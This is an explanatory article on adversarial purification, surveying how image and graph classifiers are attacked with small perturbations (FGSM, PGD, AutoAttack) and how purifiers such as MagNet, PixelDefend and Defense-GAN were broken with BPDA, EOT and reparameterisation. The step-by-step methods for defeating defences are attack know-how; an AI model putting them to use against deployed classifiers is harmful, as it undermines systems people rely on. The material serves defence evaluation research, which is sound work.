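# Adversarial purification: cleaning inputs before classification, from images to graphs

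## What adversarial inputs are and where a purifier sits

Adversarial purification defends a machine-learning classifier against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors. Every input first passes through a separate module, the purifier, which tries to remove any such changes. The classifier then labels the result. Most of the work concerns images, and a smaller body concerns graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another. The main alternative is adversarial training, which leaves the input unchanged and makes the classifier itself harder to fool.

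An adversarial example is an input with a slight, deliberate change that makes a model misclassify it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives two conditions for an altered image x′: its distance from the original x is small, and the classifier labels it incorrectly. The perturbation budget, ε, quantifies the first condition by setting the largest change an attacker may make.

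### Budgets and two kinds of accuracy

A digital colour image stores three brightness values for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. The usual budget for images, 8/255, lets an attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this limit is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the image. This is the common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes that much of the field uses for experiments. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the usual limit is 4/255. Some experiments instead cap the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), typically at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted all three values from earlier work in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, on the understanding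 that changes of this size don't alter the true label.

That understanding is only roughly right. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people attacked CIFAR-10 images, and they classified about 90% of them correctly. The original label no longer fit roughly a tenth of the images, so a perfect score on this test is not a sensible goal.

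Papers report two figures for a defended system. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that it classifies correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and in the strict definition an input counts only if the label stays correct for every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, so experimenters run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a high score may be due to a good defence or a poor attack.

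### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a change of only 8 steps in 255 can turn one class into another. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The sign of the total decides the label, for example positive for "cat" and negative for "dog".

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain cat picture scores +0.5. The attacker lowers each value with a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.031 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96. The score falls from +0.5 to −0.46, and the label changes from cat to dog. Random noise of the same size would almost never change the label, because its effects on the score mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.017.

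Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an input has n values and the weights have average size m, the worst perturbation shifts the score by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of values even though no single value changes by more than ε. They tried this perturbation on a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is far larger than 8/255, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

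Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for linearity to explain why adversarial inputs fool them, since designers make training easier by choosing components that behave almost linearly. Their main evidence is that an attack built on the linear approximation also works well on deep networks. This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

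### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights for an attacker to line up against. The gradient takes its place. Training uses a loss L, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct label y, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes how L responds to small changes in the network's parameters. The same algorithm also gives the response of L to small changes in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

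x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings any value outside the budget back within it. The attack usually starts from a random point near the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one hardened CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and its robust accuracy fell from 56.1% with a single step to 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty.

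PGD still depends on a good choice of step size and loss, and a bad choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed those choices with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls; one uses the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same if the network's outputs are all scaled up or down. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the output scores instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy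 than the original paper reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, which ranks models by their AutoAttack scores, excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks can fail against them for reasons unrelated to robustness. Many purifiers have at least one of these properties. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found AutoAttack weaker than a well-prepared PGD attack against purifiers built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

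### What the attacker knows

Results depend just as heavily on which model the attacker computes the perturbation for. A transfer attack computes it for another model, usually an undefended one, and then feeds the perturbed images to the defended system. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence to target its particular weaknesses. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows how it draws its random numbers but not their values.

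The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much weaker transferred attacks can be than direct ones. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. Accuracy fell to 86.0% on images made by running seven-step PGD on a normally trained copy of the network, to 64.2% on images made from a separately trained copy with the same hardening, and to 50.0% on images made by attacking the network itself. All three attacks used the same perturbation budget and number of steps.

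Even a defence tested with adaptive attacks may not be robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, though nearly all had been tested adaptively. In many cases, the original evaluators had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. For defences that alter the input first, Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole system, including the preprocessing step wherever possible.

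### Adversarial training

The most direct response to gradient attacks is to train on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts, where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and δ for the perturbation:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, replaces them with their attacked versions, and updates the parameters to classify those correctly. With seven attack steps per batch, this takes about eight passes through the network, compared with one in normal training.

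Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The same architecture reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss across the RobustBench catalogue. The 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images, partly because it has a better architecture. Compared with undefended models of the same or a closely related design, the adversarially trained models lose an average of 7.6 points. The most robust model in the set has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

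Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations gains limited robustness to perturbations measured in other ways.

### The purifier in front

Purification places a preprocessor, g, before an already trained classifier, f. In the notation of Athalye and colleagues, the preprocessor's output stays close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, and the defended system is f(g(x)).

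The classifier f is trained on clean inputs and their labels, without adversarial training. The purifier g needs no labels. In many designs it is a generative model trained on clean images. In others it is trained on pairs to recover the clean original from a corrupted input. The designer aims for f(g(x + δ)) ≈ f(x). In *NADD*, a recent diffusion purifier, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) state that this assumes the purifier's outputs follow the same distribution as the classifier's training data.

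In the cat example, the score was +0.5 and the attack lowered it by 0.96. If the purifier g removes exactly half of the perturbation, the score drops by only 0.48, and the remaining 0.02 is just enough to keep the label. The change in score depends on the leftover error g(x + δ) − x, which includes any blur or distortion the purifier adds. Here, an error of little more than 4 brightness steps per value is enough to flip the label if it lines up with the weights, but a random error of that size would be harmless.

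An adaptive attacker targets the purifier g and the classifier f together. The combined system f(g(x)) is itself a function of x, so PGD applies to it as it does to f alone, with g included in the loss. If g is smooth, the gradient through the combined system is often all the attacker needs. If g has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute an approximate one (BPDA), and if g behaves randomly, the attacker can average over many runs (EOT). A transfer attack is designed against the classifier alone, so surviving one is weak evidence that the purifier would withstand an adaptive attack.

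Supporters of purification claim four advantages for it. The first is specialisation, which Lee and Park (2025) emphasise in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*. Adversarial training trains one model for both accuracy and robustness, and improving one tends to reduce the other. With two modules, the classifier is trained only for accuracy and the purifier only for restoration. Second, the classifier needs no retraining, so an owner can protect a model that is already in use. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They add a third advantage, that a generative purifier is trained independently of both the threat and the classifier and might therefore cope with attacks that nobody foresaw. Fourth, one purifier can serve many classifiers. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes purification as independent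 of the classifier's architecture.

Each claim has a condition. Skipping retraining saves money only if a suitable generative model already exists, as Nie and colleagues concede in a footnote to their conference slides. A purifier that trains without attacks still has settings, such as how strongly it alters the input, and Lee and Kim observe that these can't be properly validated without adversarial examples. One purifier can serve many classifiers only if they all trained on the kind of data it outputs. Letting a classifier specialise in clean images leaves it untrained on any flaws that remain after purification. Nie and colleagues also acknowledged that earlier purifiers usually performed worse than adversarial training, especially under adaptive attacks.

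### Graphs

The same arrangement works on graphs, with edges in place of pixels. A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and each node carries features, such as the words in the paper. An adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and a feature matrix X has one row per node. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a label for each node, such as the paper's topic, by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In the widely used graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer replaces a node's row with a weighted average of its own row and its neighbours' rows, then applies learned weights. Links to nodes with many connections count for less in the average. After two layers, a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. An attacker exploits this averaging.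 Under a plain average, a paper with two neighbours on its own topic draws on three similar rows, and if the attacker adds one false link to a paper on another topic, a quarter of the average comes from that unrelated paper. The budget ε here limits the share of edges that the attacker may add or delete. Lee and Park define the purifier's task as taking the altered graph and returning one closer to the original before the GNN classifies anything.

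## The first image purifiers and how they were broken

Some of the first image purifiers were autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. Detail that doesn't fit into the list is lost, and with suitable training most of the lost detail is noise.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put an autoencoder in front of classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 grey values per image. The autoencoder compressed each image to 128 values and expanded it again, and was trained to turn attacked digits back into the originals and to return clean digits unchanged. The attack had fooled four different classifiers on nearly every digit. The autoencoder reduced the error rate on the same attacked digits to between 2.2% and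 9.2%, even when it had been trained on attacks against a different classifier. A denoising autoencoder, trained only to remove random noise, did almost as well at its better setting, with error rates of 4.9% to 11.5%.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked the purifier and the classifier together. The two form one longer neural network, so an attacker who knows about the purifier can backpropagate through both. The attack again succeeded on nearly every digit, and it needed smaller changes than an attack on the classifier alone. By Gu and Rigazio's measure, the average perturbation that fooled the convolutional classifier fell from 0.095 without the purifier to 0.038 with it, and for the other three classifiers it fell by 41% to 56%.

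Gu and Rigazio suspected that the cause was training the autoencoder without regard to the classifier. An autoencoder trained only to reproduce pixels accurately can leave or even add small errors that the classifier handles badly. Some later designers trained denoisers on the classifier's own features for this reason. Gu and Rigazio instead proposed training the classifier with a penalty on sensitivity to its input. This only modestly raised the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, from 0.084 to 0.107 for their smallest network.

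### The region of clean images

The purifiers of 2017 and 2018 relied on a geometric view of images. A digit image with 784 grey values is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static, and the few that look like digits fill a thin, curved region called the data manifold. If a model can learn from clean images where this region lies, and if attacks push images off it, then moving an image back to a nearby point in the region should undo the attack.

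In this picture, purification can fail in two ways. An attacked image may lie closest to a part of the learned region that belongs to the wrong class. The region may also contain images that the classifier gets wrong, and a purifier would not move those.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders on clean images alone. The objective is to make the output AE(x) match the input:

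minimise the average over training images x of ‖x − AE(x)‖²

MagNet uses the result both to reject images and to purify them. A detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ and rejects the image if the error is too large, since an autoencoder trained on clean images should reproduce clean images well and others badly. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of clean digits. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's predicted probabilities for x with those for AE(x) and reject the image if the two differ too much. If the detectors accept x, the purifier, which they call the reformer, replaces it with AE(x) and sends that to the classifier.

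The detectors catch large perturbations and the reformer repairs small ones. Meng and Chen showed this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err with a chosen level of confidence. Higher confidence requires larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the reformer worked best at low confidence and the detectors at high confidence. Both were weaker in between, but the system still handled more than 80% of attacked images correctly.

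In the reported experiments, the ℓ2 version of the attack cut the undefended classifiers' accuracy to 0% on both datasets, and MagNet restored it to 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images slightly on MNIST (99.4% to 99.1%) and more on CIFAR-10 (90.6% to 86.8%). The accuracies under attack count a rejected attack as a correct answer, so they can exceed clean accuracy, and they come from attacks on the classifier alone.

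When Meng and Chen gave the attacker the reformer's parameters and left out the detectors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0%. They considered this unavoidable for any imperfect classifier, so they proposed training eight different autoencoders, picking one at random, and keeping the choice secret. Attacks computed for one autoencoder left accuracy above 90% if the system used another, and accuracy under random choice was about 81%. An attacker who guessed the autoencoder would produce the same figure, since a correct guess, one time in eight, reduces accuracy to about 0% and a wrong one leaves it at about 92.5% (⅞ × 92.5 ≈ 81). The protection depended entirely on attacks not transferring between autoencoders.

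In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples transfer to MagNet without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for perturbations that would fool all 32 reformers and detectors at once. They also set a stricter threshold for their own detectors than MagNet's, so that the images would pass the real ones by a margin. The resulting images fooled the real MagNet into assigning a wrong label chosen in advance 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.30 for the undefended classifier to 0.45. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was also less effective against attacks that keep the sum of all pixel changes small, even when the attacker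 was unaware of the defence.

In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN, a similar purifier trained on attacked images. Their attack used the purifier to enlarge the perturbation. The attacked digits were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it.

### PixelDefend

An autoencoder represents the region of clean images only indirectly, through what it can reproduce. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a model that assigns every image a probability. PixelCNN is autoregressive, which means that it goes through an image value by value and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of the predictions:

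p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Song and colleagues found that PixelCNN, trained only on clean images, assigned systematically lower probabilities to attacked images than to clean ones. This fits the geometric picture, but an image can be improbable without being adversarial. Random noise lowered the probability too, yet at a budget of 8 brightness steps it cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while the strongest attack cut it to 0%.

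PixelDefend looks for the most probable image x* within a fixed distance of the input x:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Solving this exactly would take far too long, so PixelDefend works greedily. It starts at the top left corner and replaces each value in turn with the one PixelCNN rates most likely, given the values already cleaned, without moving further than ε_defend. On CIFAR-10 this limit was 16 brightness steps. A pixel value of 120 can therefore move anywhere from 104 to 136, and it becomes 131 if PixelCNN rates that most likely within the range. The limit has to exceed the attacker's budget, which the defender can only guess, but too large a limit could turn every image into the same highly probable one.

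On CIFAR-10, putting PixelDefend in front of an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy under the strongest of several attacks from 0% to 46% at a budget of 8, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. The better-known figure of 70% comes from combining an adversarially trained classifier with a variant of PixelDefend that leaves sufficiently probable images unchanged.

The attacks behind these numbers targeted the classifier without the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried attacking the whole system by writing out the purification steps as one very deep network. The gradients vanished during backpropagation, and the attack returned the original images after about ten hours for 100 images. They concluded that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find in general and invited others to try.

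### Defense-GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images from short lists of random numbers. Its generator G turns such a list, z, into an image G(z), and a second network trains alongside it to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the images that G can produce stand in for the region of clean images. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, purified an image by searching for the generated image closest to it:

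z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x. The search uses gradient descent, typically with 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, because a single start often ends in a poor match. With 100 steps on MNIST, accuracy under a transfer attack rose from 53.3% with one start to 94.6% with twenty.

Increasing the number of steps from 25 to 1,600 raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 99.6%, but accuracy under the transfer attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and then fell to 90.8%. A long search begins to reproduce the perturbation along with the digit. The best number of steps depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that choosing it without knowing the attack could be difficult.

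Samangouei and colleagues reported much higher accuracy for their defence against an attacker with full knowledge of the system than they measured for MagNet or adversarial training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, four MNIST classifiers scored between 3% and 14% without the defence and between 92% and 99% with it. They attributed the robustness partly to the search. To get the gradient of the output with respect to the input, an attacker has to backpropagate through all 200 steps, and they argued that this requires a prohibitive amount of computation as the number of steps grows.

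### Fixed transformations

Simple image processing can remove small perturbations with less computation, since it needs no model of clean images. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared five such methods on ImageNet, including JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value, in this study to one of eight levels. Cropping and rescaling averages the predictions for 30 random sections of the image. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean photographs, so that no pixel touched by the attacker remains.

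The fifth, total variation minimisation, has an explicit objective. It keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest image z that agrees with them:

minimise over z: ‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The mask m is 1 for pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest, TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness.

The classifier could reach at most 76% accuracy. Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the transformation, cropping gave 40% to 60%, while total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Retraining classifiers on transformed images improved accuracy greatly, and the best combination then reached about 71% on images attacked through the original classifier. When the attacker used the retrained classifiers instead, still without knowing the transformation, the better methods kept up to 50% accuracy, while JPEG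 compression and bit-depth reduction were weak. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be random and have no usable gradient.

### Why gradients fail

Each of these purifiers was expected to resist gradient attacks on the whole system because its steps were non-differentiable, random, or too numerous. Athalye and colleagues called these obstacles obfuscated gradients and argued that they make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them. They distinguished three kinds.

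Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step, such as rounding or JPEG compression, has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients arise when a defence uses randomness, such as random crops, so the gradient from one run may not hold for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation such as those in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Backpropagation multiplies the effects of successive steps, so over 200 steps, scaling the gradient by 0.9 each time leaves less than a billionth of it, while scaling it by 1.1 makes it almost 200 million times larger.

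Several signs point to obfuscated gradients. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or random search may find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Allowing larger changes to the image may not raise the success rate, or an attack without any limit may still fail on some images, even though a large enough change can turn any image into another. A transfer attack may also beat an attack with full knowledge, although the better-informed attack should do at least as well if it is working properly.

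Defense-GAN's own results contained two of these signs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, one classifier kept 87.9% accuracy under a one-step attack with full knowledge, but only 58.6% under a one-step attack with the same budget from a substitute network. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that on MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled even the most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of images, despite having no limit on its perturbations.

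### A rounding step and its missing gradient

Bit-depth reduction shows what an attacker can do about a shattered gradient. Suppose a purifier g rounds each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. If a pixel has brightness x = 0.48, the classifier receives 3/7, or about 0.429, and it receives the same value if the attacker raises x to 0.481. The slope of g is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where it doesn't exist.

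Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness it receives, and the purifier's gradient is 0. By the chain rule, the gradient for the whole system is 2 × 0 = 0. PGD moves the input in the direction of the gradient's sign, so it leaves the input unchanged and the system appears robust.

The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) of Athalye and colleagues corrects this. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards and obtains 0.429, but in the backward pass treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. The estimated gradient is 2 × 1 = 2, so PGD raises x. With steps of 0.01, x goes to 0.49, then 0.50, then 0.51. At 0.51 the nearest level is 4/7, so the classifier receives 0.571. A change of 0.03 in x, within the usual budget of 8/255, has moved the classifier's input by 0.143 and raised the loss by 0.29, compared with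 0.06 without the purifier.

Most pixels aren't so close to a jump. If brightness values are spread evenly between levels, a budget of 0.031 pushes about 22% of pixels across a jump. Each of those moves by 0.143, so the average change is 0.031 per pixel, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore stops the attacker's gradient, but on average it would leave the full drop of 0.96 in the score of the linear cat classifier described earlier.

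For any purifier whose output stays close to its input, the substitution reads:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

In general, the attacker can use any differentiable function that resembles the step that is hard to differentiate. The resulting gradient is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward pass has to use the real purifier. When Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend with the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack had no effect because it targeted the classifier without the purifier.

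### Averaging over randomness and avoiding long loops

For stochastic gradients the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation t before the classifier, the target is the average loss over all the transformations it might draw. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the defence k times and takes the mean:

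gradient ≈ (1/k) · [ ∇L(f(t₁(x)), y) + … + ∇L(f(tₖ(x)), y) ]

Suppose four runs give slopes of +3, −1, +2 and 0 for one pixel. The mean is +1, so the attacker raises the pixel. Using the second run alone, the attacker would have lowered it. In experiments by Athalye and colleagues, ten runs per step were enough against one randomised network. EOT and BPDA also work together, for instance against image quilting, which is both random and non-differentiable.

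For long loops, attackers can use a different approach, reparameterisation. Defense-GAN searches for the generated image nearest to the input. A perfect search would leave unchanged any image that the generator can produce, so an attacker who considers only such images can skip the search. The attacker then varies the generator's input z directly and needs a gradient through the generator only once, with no loop to unroll.

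### The 2018 re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on the defences in all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions each defence's designers had set. The other two defences were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and a weaker variant of it.

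Four of the seven alter the image before classification. One of them, random resizing and padding, changes the image's size by a random amount and surrounds it with a random border.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations (strongest) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
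| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92% to 99% | 55% |

EOT made it practical to attack random resizing over many random patterns, which the defense's designers had called computationally impossible. BPDA broke PixelDefend with the simplest stand-in, the identity function, and so avoided the vanishing gradients that had stopped Song and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues also placed PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found no gain over that classifier alone. This undercuts the 70% figure, which came from such a combination.

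Defense-GAN held out best because its search is imperfect. Using reparameterisation, Athalye and colleagues found generated digits that looked like the originals and fooled the classifier every time, with perturbations on average only 1.46 times as large as those that fool the undefended classifier. The learned region therefore contains adversarial examples, and a version of Defense-GAN with a perfect search would have 0% accuracy. The real one often returns a slightly different image even when the generator can produce the input exactly, and the difference can spoil the attack. BPDA overcame this on 45% of the digits, and Athalye and colleagues left open whether a better attack on the imperfect search would do more. These results are for MNIST, which is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10, and nobody had shown Defense-GAN to work on CIFAR-10.

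The Defense-GAN result weakens the geometric picture more than the other failures do, because the attack succeeded inside the clean region. PixelDefend and the fixed transformations might have failed because they moved images towards that region imprecisely. A classifier can still misclassify an image that is close to what a generative model treats as a normal digit.

### What a new defence had to show

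After these failures, the burden of proof moved to the designer. Carlini and Wagner had already asked for attacks with full knowledge of the defence and, where the defender keeps some parameters secret, for attacks on a copy the attacker had built. Athalye and colleagues added that a paper should state what the attacker knows and may change, and should claim a specific accuracy at a specific budget, so that others can test it. An image should count as robust only if every attack tried on it fails. In their view, a defence is not more robust than another because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. By this standard, the ten hours that Song and colleagues spent on 100 images did not show that PixelDefend was robust.

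Researchers quickly adopted part of this advice. Tramèr and colleagues reported that almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They could still break the thirteen defences in their study with known techniques, so they attributed the remaining problem to how evaluators designed their attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent and adding complications only when it fails. Complex defences often depend on one or two components, and attacking those can be simpler and more effective than attacking the whole system. The attacker's loss function also needs to be chosen carefully, because many evaluations maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the image closer to misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. If gradients are unreliable, the evaluator should also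 try attacks that use only the system's outputs. They insist that no fixed suite of attacks can replace this work, because each defence fails in its own way.

Their advice also covers defences combined with adversarial training. These combinations often turned out less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack produces a model that resists only weak attacks. The 2018 re-evaluation had already found this with a defence that recodes brightness values. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 but kept only 30% under BPDA, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes adversarial training as performing poorly, but as one of the few defences to have kept any advantage under such testing.

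Some purifiers, such as Defense-GAN, run an optimisation on each new image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that optimise at test time, seven of them purifiers, and found that the reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. They warn that BPDA with the identity function, which had been enough to break PixelDefend, can be too weak when the purifier runs for many steps, so a failed BPDA attack doesn't show that a purifier is robust.

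Even transfer attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial example. One team ran it on a robust classifier and then tested their defended version of the same classifier on the results, so most of their "attacked" images were clean. In the re-test by Croce and colleagues, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. When they instead transferred images that maximised the loss, whether or not those images fooled the first classifier, accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the classifier without the defence.

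Many earlier claims lacked that last comparison, with the same classifier and no defence in front of it, or based it on weak attacks. Four of the seven purifiers were used with classifiers that were already robust. One of these four made no difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the other three lowered it by 1.0, 2.0 and 5.5 percentage points. With purification, classification took 8 to 407 times as long.

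The other three purifiers protected classifiers with little or no robustness of their own, and purification helped. Two raised accuracy only slightly, from 0% to 3.7% and from 7.7% to 12.6%. The third, a randomised purifier built on a generative model, raised it from 0% to 33.7%, though its designers had reported 69.7%. It took 176 times as long as the classifier alone. Diffusion purifiers are also randomised, and they often clean an image in many steps, which makes accurate gradients hard to obtain.

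## Purifying images by adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification grew out of two earlier purifiers that move an image, in many small steps, towards images that a model considers more probable.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used an energy-based model, a neural network U that gives each image a single number called its energy. Low energy means high probability:

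p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for images, but the purifier needs only the slope of U, which doesn't involve Z. Each step, known as a Langevin step, moves the image slightly downhill in energy and adds a little random noise:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · zₖ

Here τ sets the step size and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting image, so the attacker's perturbation is gone. The class would eventually disappear too, but this takes much longer because the walk stays among images that resemble the first one for a long time. The defence therefore works after the perturbation is gone and before the class is lost. On CIFAR-10, runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps. Hill and colleagues chose 1,500.

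They also averaged the classifier's outputs over about 150 runs per image, because a single run could mislabel a borderline image by chance. Clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 84.1%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.9% under BPDA combined with EOT, compared with 45.8% under PGD for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Learning which way to move

In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) needed far fewer steps because they trained a network to directly predict the direction in which to move the image. This direction is the score, ∇ₓ log p(x), which is the direction of pixel changes that raises the image's log-probability fastest. For an energy-based model, the score equals −∇U(x).

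Denoising score matching learns the score from clean images alone. It adds Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ to a clean image x, and trains the network s to lead the noisy image x̃ back:

minimise the average of ‖x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) − x‖²

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.40, and noise with σ = 0.25 raises it to 0.65. The ideal output is then −4, because 0.65 + 0.0625 × (−4) = 0.40. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the network can at best point towards their average.

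The resulting purifier, ADP, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the input, then follows the score for a few steps without adding more noise. It averages the classifier's predictions over ten such runs. Yoon and colleagues reasoned that the initial noise, eight times as large as a perturbation of 8/255, would drown out the perturbation and make the image look like the network's training data.

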